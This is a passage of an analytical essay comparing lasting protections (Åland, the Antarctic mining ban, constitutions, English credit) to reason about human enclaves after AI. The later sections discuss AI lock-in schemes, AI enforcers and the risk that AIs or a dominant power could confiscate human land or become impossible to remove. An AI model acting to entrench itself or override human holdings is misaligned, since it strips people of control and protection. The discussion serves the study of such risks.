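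So the rules have kept Finnish speakers from outnumbering the islanders, which is what the islanders feared in 1921. They have done less to stop a gradual fall in the share of Swedish speakers, because people can live on Åland and work as employees without the right of domicile. But many newcomers and their children will learn Swedish, so figures on first languages overstate how quickly the islands are changing.

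Swedish speakers on the mainland have no comparable control over land. The Swedish-speaking share of Finland's whole population fell from 11% in 1920 to about 5% today. In Espoo, next to Helsinki, Swedish speakers were a majority until around the middle of the twentieth century and are now about 6%. These declines suggest that Åland's protection mattered, but the comparison isn't fair, because the capital's suburbs attracted far more people than a group of islands would have. Åland is also close to Sweden, so islanders can study, work and watch television in Swedish without much help from Finland.

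### The soldiers came back twice

The promise to keep Åland free of soldiers has a much worse record than Åland's autonomy. Russia made the promise in 1856 but fortified the islands during the First World War. Britain and France, the only other parties, were now Russia's allies, so they had no wish to punish the breach.

By 1939 Finland and Sweden wanted to fortify part of Åland, but Sweden withdrew after the Soviet Union objected. When the Soviet Union attacked Finland that November, Finland sent troops to Åland and laid mines. The 1921 convention allowed at least some of these measures. After Finland lost the war, a 1940 treaty with the Soviet Union required Finland to remove its forces and accept a Soviet consulate in Mariehamn, Åland's capital, to check that it had done so.

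Finland sent troops back to Åland in June 1941, when it joined Germany's war against the Soviet Union. The League's Council, which was supposed to organise a response, had stopped meeting. Finland withdrew its troops again after making peace with the Soviet Union in 1944, and the 1947 peace treaty confirmed that Åland must stay demilitarised.

Åland's demilitarization failed in both world wars, when the islands were most useful to an army. It returned each time because a nearby power wanted it. After the first war, Sweden feared a base close to Stockholm, and after the second, the Soviet Union feared one near the route to Leningrad. The loss was also reversible because troops can be withdrawn. Åland's own government continued to operate through the Second World War, and Finland didn't use the emergency to abolish it.

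### Joining the European Union

Finland's entry to the EU in 1995 threatened the land rules, because the single market generally lets citizens of one member state buy property and start businesses in another. Finland negotiated a protocol that let Åland keep its restrictions on land and business. Åland then held its own referendum in November 1994, and about 74% voted to join. The protocol is part of the accession treaty, so the other member states can't remove it without Finland's agreement.

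It also keeps Åland outside the EU's value-added tax area. Ferries between Sweden and Finland can sell tax-free goods if they stop there, which helps pay for far more sailings than Åland's 30,000 people could support. This gives the ferry companies, and the islanders who work for them, a financial reason to defend Åland's special status.

EU membership still weakened some local customs. In 2005 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Finland over the spring hunting of sea ducks in Åland, and in 2006 it ruled against Finland again because Åland had not banned snus, a moist tobacco that people put under the lip. Åland's negotiators had secured an exemption for land, which they knew was at risk, but not for everything else that EU law might later affect.

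By now, several agreements protect different parts of Åland's status:

| Agreement | Main protection | Who must agree to change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 convention | No bases; neutral in war | The states that are parties to it |
| 1940 treaty | No bases | Finland and Russia |
| Autonomy Act | Self-government and the right of domicile | Finland's and Åland's parliaments |
| 1994 EU accession protocol | Limits on land and business within the EU | All EU member states |

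### After Finland joined NATO

Finland joined NATO in April 2023, the year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Since the invasion, most contributors to the public debate have treated Åland's demilitarisation as a problem for Finland's defence, according to Nya Åland's *Professor*. Critics argue that it is out of date because it prevents Finland from preparing to defend the islands until a war has almost begun.

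Peifer replies that Finland would gain little by stationing troops there, because its existing forces can do most of what is needed. He adds that breaking the agreement would give Russia useful propaganda and damage Finland's reputation, as a small country, for keeping its word. In terms of the lasting condition from the first section, Peifer thinks Finland gives up little by keeping the agreement and would face a substantial penalty for breaking it. If he is right, the present calm is only weak evidence that the protection would hold if Finland had more to gain by ending it.

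Finnish politics remains divided over Åland's military status. The Social Democrats support demilitarisation, according to a letter in Ålandstidningen, *SDP står starkt bakom demilitariseringen* (2026). Nya Åland's *Beväringsförbundet vill se värnplikt på Åland* reports that the national conscripts' union wants islanders to do military or civilian service like other Finns. People with the right of domicile are currently exempt from military service unless they moved to Åland after the age of 12.

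A dispute over property in autumn 2026 tested the autonomy law more directly. *Loppet kört* (Jakobsson, 2026) reports that on 14 October Finland's minister for Åland affairs said there would be no complete revision of the Autonomy Act. Åland had hoped the revision would strengthen the position of Swedish. *Det här gick Åland miste om* (Smeds, 2026) reports that the Åland politician Harry Jansson blamed the nationalist Finns Party for the failure.

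Finland still wanted the power to take property on Åland that might threaten national security. Its defence minister argued that hostile buyers could use property to destabilise the country, according to Demokraatti's *Häkkänen* (2026). Under the bill Finland's government announced on 19 November, the defence ministry could authorise a compulsory purchase only if Åland's government consented. Åland's parliament would also have to approve the bill, as reported in Nordic Defence Sector's *Finland wants to be able to redeem properties in Åland* (2026).

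The bill would also let Åland require business owners to know Swedish. Jansson said Åland would reject the bill if anyone made it even slightly worse (Smeds 2026, *Harry Jansson*). Finland has nearly 200 times as many people and regards the matter as urgent, yet it has had to write Åland's consent into the bill and allow something the islanders wanted. This is good evidence that the veto has force.

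Åland has less influence over laws it can't veto. Two days later, its government (LR) complained that Finland had ignored its objections to a new emergency powers bill (Smeds 2026, *LR*). A stronger protector is most likely to want to be free of its promises during an emergency, so this could be the more important of the two bills.

### Freezing the claims to Antarctica

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlap. In 1959 these seven signed the Antarctic Treaty with Belgium, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States. The treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and lets the parties inspect one another's stations.

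The Antarctic Treaty leaves territorial claims unsettled. No country has to give up its claim or recognise anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no country can make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country does there strengthens or weakens its position. Countries therefore can't gain land by building more research stations, which removes one reason to race for it.

This arrangement survived a war between two of the claimants. In 1982 Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands, and the last Argentine garrison surrendered on Southern Thule, about 60 km north of where the treaty area begins. Both countries stayed in the treaty. Its survival through the war is better evidence of good design than several decades of peace would be, although neither side had much to gain by fighting over Antarctica while their dispute was about the islands.

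### The mining agreement that failed

The 1959 treaty doesn't ban mining. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, governments worried that somebody might find oil in Antarctica before there were rules for extracting it. They spent six years negotiating the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* and adopted it in June 1988. It would have allowed mining under strict conditions.

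The convention could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim joined. In 1989 Australia and France refused and proposed complete environmental protection instead. Environmental groups had campaigned for years for a "World Park Antarctica", according to Maritime Professional. Two accidents in 1989 helped their campaign. An Argentine supply ship spilled diesel off the Antarctic Peninsula in January, and the Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March.

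The claimants had wanted a veto to protect their interests in mining, but that veto stopped the mining agreement. In 1991 the parties signed the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* in Madrid. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. The Protocol took effect in 1998.

The governments changed direction in only three years, but none of them had to close a mine or cancel a profitable contract. Nobody had found a deposit worth mining under ice that averages about two kilometres thick. The governments gave up possible future income, which is much easier than giving up existing income.

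### What can change in 2048

Many people believe that the mining ban expires in 2048. It doesn't, and there is no automatic review that year, as Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* explains. The confusion comes largely from a clause about reviews 50 years after the Protocol took effect, according to ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty* (2024). (ASOC is the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups.)

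Until 2048, changing the Protocol takes the unanimous agreement of the consultative parties, the states with a vote in Antarctic decisions. There were 26 of them in 1991 and 29 in 2025. From 2048 any one of them can call a review conference. ASOC's *Introducing the Protocol* sets out the two stages that would follow:

1. A majority of the consultative parties must adopt the change, including three-quarters of those from 1991. Three-quarters of 26 is 19.5, so at least 20 must agree, and seven can block it.
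2. Three-quarters of the present parties must ratify the change, including all 26 from 1991. Any one of those 26 can therefore keep it from taking effect.

The ban in Article 7 also stays in place until binding rules for mining are in force, so a conference can't delete it and leave mining unregulated. The British government's notes to the *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013) confirm that this condition applies in addition to the voting rules.

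In 1991 the United States insisted on a way around the second stage. If a conference adopts a change that hasn't taken effect within three years, any party can give notice that it is leaving the Protocol, and is free two years later. If a conference adopted a change in 2048, for example, a party could leave in 2053. A country that refused to ratify would then have to weigh mining under agreed rules against mining by states that had left.

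Countries can use this exit only after at least 20 of the original 26 have supported a change, so one country can't force it open alone. A state that left would still belong to the 1959 treaty unless it withdrew from that too. Because the treaty freezes territorial claims, no government could give a mining company a universally recognised title to Antarctic land, and few companies would spend billions on a mine that another country might call illegal.

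### Krill, marine reserves and surveys for oil

Fishing is a better test than mining, because Antarctic seafood is already profitable. A separate convention, in force since 1982, governs the fishery for krill, small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat. Companies use krill in fish feed and dietary supplements. The main fishing area has an overall limit of 620,000 tonnes a year, about 1% of the estimated krill there. The greater danger is that ships will concentrate on the places where penguins feed, rather than that they will catch all the krill.

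A rule used to spread the catch across the area to reduce that danger, but in 2024 the members couldn't agree to renew it. In August 2025 the fishery reached its total limit for the first time and closed early.

The same need for agreement has held up new marine reserves. In 2016 the members created one in the Ross Sea that covers 1.55 million square kilometres, most of it closed to commercial fishing. China and Russia have since repeatedly blocked proposals for other large reserves. The unanimity requirement makes existing rules hard to change, whether by lifting the mining ban or by protecting more of the sea. Unlike the mining ban, the Ross Sea reserve expires after 35 years unless the members renew it.

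Russia has surveyed the seabed around Antarctica with seismic equipment, which can also help to find oil. In 2020 its state geological company announced an estimate of about 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas. At 7.3 barrels a tonne, that is 511 billion barrels, the figure that alarmed members of the British parliament in 2024. The estimate covers all the oil and gas that may lie underground, including any that would be unprofitable to extract. Russia says the work is scientific, and Article 7 allows scientific research.

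Whaling shows how far a government can stretch that sort of exception. Japan killed thousands of whales in the Southern Ocean under research permits and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the programme's permits were not for scientific research. A seismic survey does far less harm than a whaling fleet, but it could reduce the uncertainty that now discourages oil companies.

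### Good design or low opportunity cost?

The wartime record is the best evidence that much of Åland's success comes from how little other countries give up by respecting its protection. Armies that badly wanted the islands came despite a convention with ten signatories. Krill fishing in Antarctica supports the same explanation, since countries that readily ban mining find it much harder to agree on limits for krill fishing, which already makes money.

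Design is a stronger explanation for the survival of Åland's land rules and self-government. Buyers from Stockholm and Helsinki would probably pay well for summer houses by the sea, and without the protocol EU law would have opened the market to them. The 2026 property bill also tests the design directly, because Finland wanted something and had to ask for it. But the stakes in both cases were modest. Finland could do without a few holiday plots, and nothing found on Åland has been as valuable to Finland as the Black Hills gold was to the United States.

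In the case of the Antarctic mining ban, the evidence is not yet enough to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose, with invented figures, that oil from Antarctica would cost $200 a barrel to produce and sell for $70. No company would drill, whether or not the ban worked. If better machines cut the cost by 5% a year, drilling would break even after about 20 years. At 30% a year, it would take about three. That would be the first serious test of the voting rules, and it could come well before 2048, while any single country could still veto a change to the ban but none could be sure that the others would obey it.

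## What the lasting protections had in common, and what enclaves after AI would need

Comparing Antarctica's mining ban with other protections helps show whether protections last because they are well designed or because keeping them means giving up little. A cause that seems to explain why one protection lasted often fails to explain another.

| What the rule sheltered | Who could end it | How the opportunity cost moved | Who could punish a breach | Could insiders sell? | Outcome |
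|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday rest in American states | State legislatures and courts | No clear jump | Nobody outside the state | Not land | All but eight states had laws; 13 kept some form by 2006 |
| Sunday rest in Germany | Two-thirds of both houses of parliament | Rose slightly with unstaffed shops | Churches and unions, in court | Not land | In force, with more exceptions |
| Small manufacturers in India | The government | Rose with imports and new technology | Nobody | Not land | Abolished in stages, 1997–2015 |
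| Bears Ears | Congress, or a president (disputed) | Rose with demand for minerals | Tribes and campaigners, in court | No | Cut in 2017, restored in 2021, cut again in 2026 |
| Virunga | The Congolese government | High once companies wanted the oil | Investors and foreign governments, but only against companies | No | No oil wells, but rebels took much of the park |
| The Black Hills | Congress | Jumped in 1874 with the discovery of gold | Nobody, until Congress allowed a lawsuit in 1920 | Only if three-quarters of the men signed | Lost in 1877 |
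| Tribal land under allotment | Congress | Rose with settlement | Nobody | Yes, once a plot left trust | About 65% lost in 47 years |
| North Sentinel | The Indian government | Stayed low | Police and islanders, against intruders | No | Intact, with a few landings |
| Great Nicobar | The Indian government | Rose with plans for a port | Mostly outsiders, in court | No | Government releasing nearly 10% of the reserve |
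| Yanomami territory | The Brazilian government | Rose with the gold price | The government, when it chose to | No | Title intact, but thousands of miners came back |
| Juukan Gorge | A state minister | Ore worth about US$96 million | Investors, after the blast | Owners had signed away their right to object | Blasted in 2020 |
| Åland's self-government and land | Finland's and Åland's parliaments together | Modest | Finnish courts and voters | Mostly to other islanders | Self-governing since 1922 |
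| Åland's ban on soldiers | The treaty states | Jumped in both world wars | Neighbouring powers, when free to act | Not land | Broken in both wars, restored after each |
| Antarctica's mining ban | All the voting parties (a different procedure from 2048) | Low so far | Other parties, weakly | Nobody has a recognised title | In force since 1998 |

The table is a selection that favours protections people have studied, which tend to be famous failures or famous successes. Counting the rows that ended badly therefore wouldn't give a common failure rate or the odds for an enclave after AI.

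### Causes that fit some cases and not others

Low opportunity cost explains more of the table than anything else. North Sentinel, Antarctica and peacetime Åland stayed protected while few people wanted them, and the Sioux lost the Black Hills less than three years after soldiers confirmed the gold. But Rio Tinto blasted Juukan Gorge for ore worth only about 1% of its profit that year. Protection can also survive a high opportunity cost. Virunga still has no oil wells, and Congress refused for 30 years to open Alaska's Arctic refuge to drilling.

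A rule requiring the residents' consent worked on Åland, where the constitution backs it, and failed for the Sioux and the Kiowa, whose treaties Congress could override.

Restrictions on selling land also have a mixed record. Tribes lost land quickly once individuals could sell their plots, while Åland's islanders kept theirs under a rule that mostly limits buyers to other islanders. But miners poisoned the rivers on Yanomami land even though nobody could buy it.

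Outside pressure drove an oil company out of Virunga but didn't stop Dresden from building its bridge. On Åland, it failed while the guarantors were Russia's allies and worked once neighbouring powers feared a military base near their own cities.

Residents' ability to fight back explains little about which protections lasted. The Sioux lost their land within a year of beating Custer, while the Sentinelese still have their island even though they couldn't resist a modern navy. A sympathetic government can achieve a great deal, as the end of allotment and the expulsion of miners from Yanomami land both suggest, but Bears Ears shows how quickly an election can change a government's sympathies.

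Åland's land rules and Germany's Sunday rules are the best examples of protections that lasted despite pressure to weaken them. In both cases, people who benefited could block a change before it did harm, using a constitution that the protector needed for other purposes. This pattern is promising, but it comes from two rich European democracies at peace, where only a few summer houses and Sunday shopping were at stake.

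### How small yearly risks add up

If a protection has the same risk q of failing every year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − q)^n.

| Risk each year | Chance of lasting a century | Chance of lasting a thousand years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A 1% yearly risk of failure is easy to overlook. An official who guarded the enclave for 30 years would have a 74% chance of never seeing it fail. But to have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, an enclave needs a yearly risk of about one in 10,000, and nobody could confirm a figure that low from a few decades of experience.

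Uncertainty about the risk makes long survival more likely than the table suggests. Suppose half of all enclaves have a yearly risk of 0.1% and the other half 1.9%, so that the average is still 1%. Then 53% survive a century and 18% survive a thousand years, because nearly all the late survivors come from the safer half. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works out the case where the risk could equally well be anything from zero to some maximum K. The chance of lasting t years is then

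S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / Kt,

which gets close to 1/Kt as time passes. With K at 2% a year, that gives 43% for a century and 5% for a thousand years.

This produces the Lindy effect, in which the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. Under Ord's formula, something that has survived for a long time has about an even chance of lasting that long again, which for Åland's self-government would mean another century. Long survival shows only that a protection was probably one of the safer kind, not that it has become stronger.

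Ord also finds that the effect survives if the underlying risk rises as a power of time, but not if it rises exponentially, as it does for ageing humans. If the danger to an enclave grows in step with the value of its land, and that value grows exponentially, the enclave's long history becomes a poor guide to its future survival. An enclave with a constant yearly risk of 0.1% has an even chance of lasting 693 years. If the risk starts at 0.1% and grows by 3% a year, that period falls to about 104 years, and with 30% growth it falls to about 20.

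Enclaves can also share risks. If ten enclaves each have an independent 1% risk of failing each year, the chance that at least one survives a century is 99%. If all ten depend on one law or one AI system, and fail when it fails, the chance is only 37%. More realistically, if half of each enclave's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a war, the chance that at least one survives can't exceed about 61%, even with a thousand enclaves. Founders would therefore gain more from adding separate protectors than from adding sites under the same one.

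### How long constitutions last

Of all the promises made by the powerful, constitutions have the most nearly complete record. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, which left 192 in force. They estimate that half end by age 18 and only 19% last 50 years. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the book that followed, puts the median lifespan at 19 years.

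The risk falls with age, but not by much. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009), an excerpt from the book, gives a peak of about 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions a year at age fifteen, and about 20 per 1,000 at age fifty. These rates look too low, since a steady 27 per 1,000 would leave 59% alive after nineteen years, so how the risk changes with age is more useful than the exact rates. At 20 per 1,000, a fifty-year-old constitution would have a 36% chance of lasting another fifty years.

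Elkins and his co-authors trace most of these deaths to a leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids. The leader can give up, amend the constitution legally, or discard it. War, a coup, a change of regime or a constitution that is hard to amend makes the last option more likely. They estimated how easy each amendment procedure was, allowing for other influences on reform, and found that an easily amended constitution had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, against 13% for a rigid one.

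The usual example is Norway's constitution, which dates from 1814. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton attribute its long life to how easily Norwegians can change it. By 2014, only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years, though many of the others had been adopted less than a century earlier.

This finding suggests that founders should entrench as little as possible. It doesn't show that they should entrench nothing, because a constitution can survive by giving up a clause that an enclave needs, such as one protecting its farmland. Åland is on its third autonomy act in about a century, and each revision updated the division of powers without removing the islanders' veto. If every detail had been equally hard to change, Finland would have had more reason to look for a way around the whole arrangement.

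Approval by referendum or an elected convention also helped constitutions last longer, but only in democracies. A vote presumably adds little if voters had no real chance to say no, which is the complaint about the consent officials obtained on Great Nicobar.

### Why a ruler would keep a promise

Economists call a promise a credible commitment if the person making it will still have good reason to keep it when they are later tempted to break it. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, examine such commitments through loans to English kings. A king can refuse to repay a loan. His reputation gives him some reason to repay, because he may want to borrow again. But a king who expects to lose a war cares much less about future loans than about money now, so reputation tends to fail in the emergencies when lenders need it.

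James I borrowed about £100,000 for one year in 1617. He paid the interest at the end of the year, refused to repay the principal, and made the lenders renew the loan. They got their money back in 1628, after his death.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's agreement to change the terms of a loan. The Crown could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against it, and Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new loans. From 1694 much of the lending went through the Bank of England, which would have had to stop payments if the government missed its interest, so a default would have cut off new loans almost at once. North and Weingast think the settlement also held because Parliament had already removed two kings and could plausibly remove another, and because it gave the new king enough tax revenue to fight France, so he had less need to seize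 property.

Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which suggests that lenders trusted the new arrangement. Some economic historians doubt that it changed so much, partly because interest rates did not fall immediately. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, accepts that extra vetoes can make a promise more believable, but argues that this depends on whose interests the veto holders represent. England's lenders were safe because people like them sat in Parliament. The same Parliament, in which villagers had no seats, later passed thousands of enclosure acts that ended their rights to common land.

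An older example in North and Weingast's article is more worrying for humans after AI. Edward I of England kept faith with the Jews while he needed their loans. He confiscated their wealth in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale and could supply him with money instead. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a wealthy religious order, in similar circumstances.

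### Designing an enclave

Requiring consent from several bodies helps if they want different things. Suppose three bodies each have a 20% chance of approving a harmful change in a given decade. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve it is 0.8%, but if they always vote together, it is still 20%. For an enclave, at least one of the required consents should belong to the residents, and changing the list of consents should require the same consents. A veto also blocks improvements, as in the deadlock over Antarctic marine reserves, so it should cover only what the residents can't live without, such as their land, air, water and the veto itself.

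Inalienable title prevents an enclave from disappearing one sale at a time. Without a tax exemption as well, residents may not be able to afford to stay. Inalienable title also makes it harder for them to borrow, because banks rarely lend against land they can't take and sell. And a community that can't sell plot by plot might still vote to sell everything. If a data centre company offers $10 billion for land where 1,000 people live, each of them would have to turn down $10 million to keep it. Åland's compromise, which lets residents sell to one another, gives them somewhat more freedom but doesn't reduce this temptation.

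An outside guarantor has to care about the outcome, be strong enough to affect it and not depend on the protector. Elkins and his colleagues point out that constitutions normally have no such guarantor, so citizens or rival politicians must enforce them together. Anyone who confronts a ruler alone will probably lose, and people will hold back unless they are sure others will join them. A written rule helps by giving everyone the same definition of a breach. An enclave could make breaches even easier to recognize by having a boundary that any guarantor can check by satellite and no exceptions that require legal interpretation.

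Guards and inspectors cost money every year, and many conservation projects have faded away because their funding stopped. An endowment could pay for them. If protection costs $10 million a year, rising by 2% annually, and investments earn 5%, the fund needs 10/(0.05 − 0.02), or about $333 million. If costs rise by 4%, it needs $1 billion, and if they rise as fast as the investments do, no fixed sum is enough. Faster economic growth may raise both costs and returns, so a higher return doesn't necessarily make the fund safer. The fund must also be held where the protector can't freeze it. It works best if it covers something the protector would otherwise have to pay for, as English taxes did after 1688.

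Penalties have to arrive before the damage becomes permanent. The award for the Black Hills came 103 years after Congress took them, and it couldn't give the Sioux what they wanted. If a protector discounts the future at 3% a year, a fine due in ten years deters it 74% as much as one due today. At 30%, the fine deters it only 7% as much. Better arrangements would stop work automatically when a guarantor objects, or make the protector put down a valuable deposit that it loses as soon as it crosses the boundary. Rio Tinto removed seven explosive charges that threatened sites it had no permission to damage, so a prompt and certain penalty can work even after explosives are in place.

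The right to leave protects residents, including children who never agreed to live there, and it is the clearest difference between an enclave and a prison or a zoo. But it can also empty the enclave. If departures exceed arrivals and births by 1% of the population a year, the population falls to 37% of its original size after a century. Forcing people to stay would defeat the purpose, so founders would have to make staying attractive, perhaps by letting in outside medicine and allowing people who leave to come back. Residents also need somewhere to go, since people who left the only habitable reserve on Earth would depend on the same AIs with less protection.

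### What AI changes

Economic growth could become too fast for the institutions that defend an enclave to keep up. Lawsuits over the 2017 cuts to Bears Ears have lasted almost nine years without a ruling on whether the cuts were legal. In nine years, an economy growing at 3% a year grows by about 30%, while one growing at 30% a year grows more than tenfold. At that rate, disputed land might become ten times as valuable before a court ruled on it.

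Residents may also have no way to punish a breach. English kings knew that Parliament could depose them, and Finnish ministers can lose elections. But people whose work and armies no longer matter couldn't remove an AI or pressure it by striking. Any threat of punishment would have to come from other AIs, or from mechanisms that people had set up while they still held power.

That machinery might work far better than any human institution. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by AGI could faithfully pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises the method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). For a single dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent, it has four steps:

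1. Train an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AGI enough power to do so, for example by building every police and military robot to obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. Regularly wake an original copy to check that the working versions haven't drifted from their purpose.

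MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of the American founders what they meant, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court. Countries with no dominant power over them could bind themselves by treaty in the same way, if each could inspect the others' military AIs and confirm that they would uphold it. Such a treaty could protect an enclave.

Keeping several copies of an AI is a very good way to correct random errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of corruption in a year, and the majority can overrule and repair a faulty one, the chance that a majority goes wrong is 0.03%. With five copies it is about one in 100,000. But the copies share a design, so if the AI's makers misunderstood what they were training it to want, every copy will have the same fault and a majority vote won't catch it.

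The argument therefore depends on strong assumptions. Developers must be able to give an AI a precise goal and verify that the AI has adopted it, which nobody can yet do reliably. The AI must apply the rule sensibly in situations that the people who wrote it never imagined. The enforcers must be able to hold off every rival, either because one power dominates the world or because defence has become much easier than attack. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them.

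The economist Robin Hanson argues that lasting forever doesn't imply staying the same. Cities, firms and clubs can outlive their founders by centuries, but their values often change completely. Software can be copied perfectly, but in practice it decays as everything around it changes. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier MacAskill book, Hanson also doubts that one power will pull far enough ahead to impose its values on everyone. Even if one did, he expects it to meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, a limit that an enclave could accept.

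Checking against a stored original answers part of Hanson's objection, since a city can't consult its founders. But that check doesn't help when a rule has stopped making sense. Elkins and his colleagues note that Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph. An AI that enforced those articles perfectly today would do almost nothing useful.

A mistaken rule would be worse than an obsolete one. The American constitution of 1787 stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and it prohibited any earlier amendment to that clause. Both restrictions expired that year, and Congress outlawed the trade as soon as it could. If the founders had left out the date and had an incorruptible enforcer, the trade might have continued for as long as the enforcer did. MacAskill worries more generally that people who can design their successors' preferences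 may make the moral prejudices of their own time permanent. The founders of an enclave would probably be just as confident in their values as people in 1787 were.

An AI enforcer is therefore safest with a narrow job, such as keeping outsiders from taking the land without consent, while the residents remain free to change their own laws. It would still need a procedure for correcting the rule it enforces, and someone could take control of that procedure. This is a smaller version of Carlsmith's dilemma about control. Hanson similarly warns that any central power able to limit competition is itself dangerous.

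These problems do not all have to be solved at once. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government secure for 10 years uses that time to become secure for another 20, and then for 40. If each stage lasts twice as long as the one before and has a 10% chance of failure, the government has about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which cover more than 10,000 years. A protection with a 10% risk of failure every decade has the same chance of lasting just a century. An enclave could use the same strategy if its first agreement gave it enough time to negotiate a stronger one, but a protector could also use it to make itself impossible to remove.

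### Where each proposal is weakest

An agreement to leave Earth to humans could have most of these features. The boundary is easy to see, AIs would have plenty of room elsewhere, and several groups of AIs could guarantee it to one another by treaty. It would be weakest before AIs had moved into space, when they would give up the most by leaving Earth alone and the guarantee would be untested. People would need an enforceable agreement before AIs could win a fight, and preferably before anyone divided up space. Whoever claims a place there first may keep it, and the division could happen quickly. MacAskill estimates that launching small probes to every star system in the galaxy, and to every galaxy within reach, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output.

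Property law shared by humans and AIs already has courts, written titles and owners with a reason to defend them. Its weakest point is the assumption that AIs would see an attack on human owners as a threat to themselves. Edward I's treatment of the Jews and American settlers' treatment of tribes suggest that people can rob a separate, replaceable group while still trusting the law among themselves. Mixing ownership might help. If humans and AIs held shares in the same funds, and those funds owned both the farms and the data centres, nobody could confiscate the human part without also taking from AIs. But this would protect people's income better than their homes, since a fund manager might reasonably decide to replace the farms.

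Reserved jobs are easier to start, because governments can pass the laws now and people still have votes to defend them. Their main weakness is that people can evade the laws without repealing them, which even a veto over repeal can't prevent. The laws are most likely to work where customers would notice and object, as parents would if a robot met them at the nursery. Where customers can't tell that a machine did the work, or prefer the machine, inspectors would have to enforce the laws against both employers and customers.
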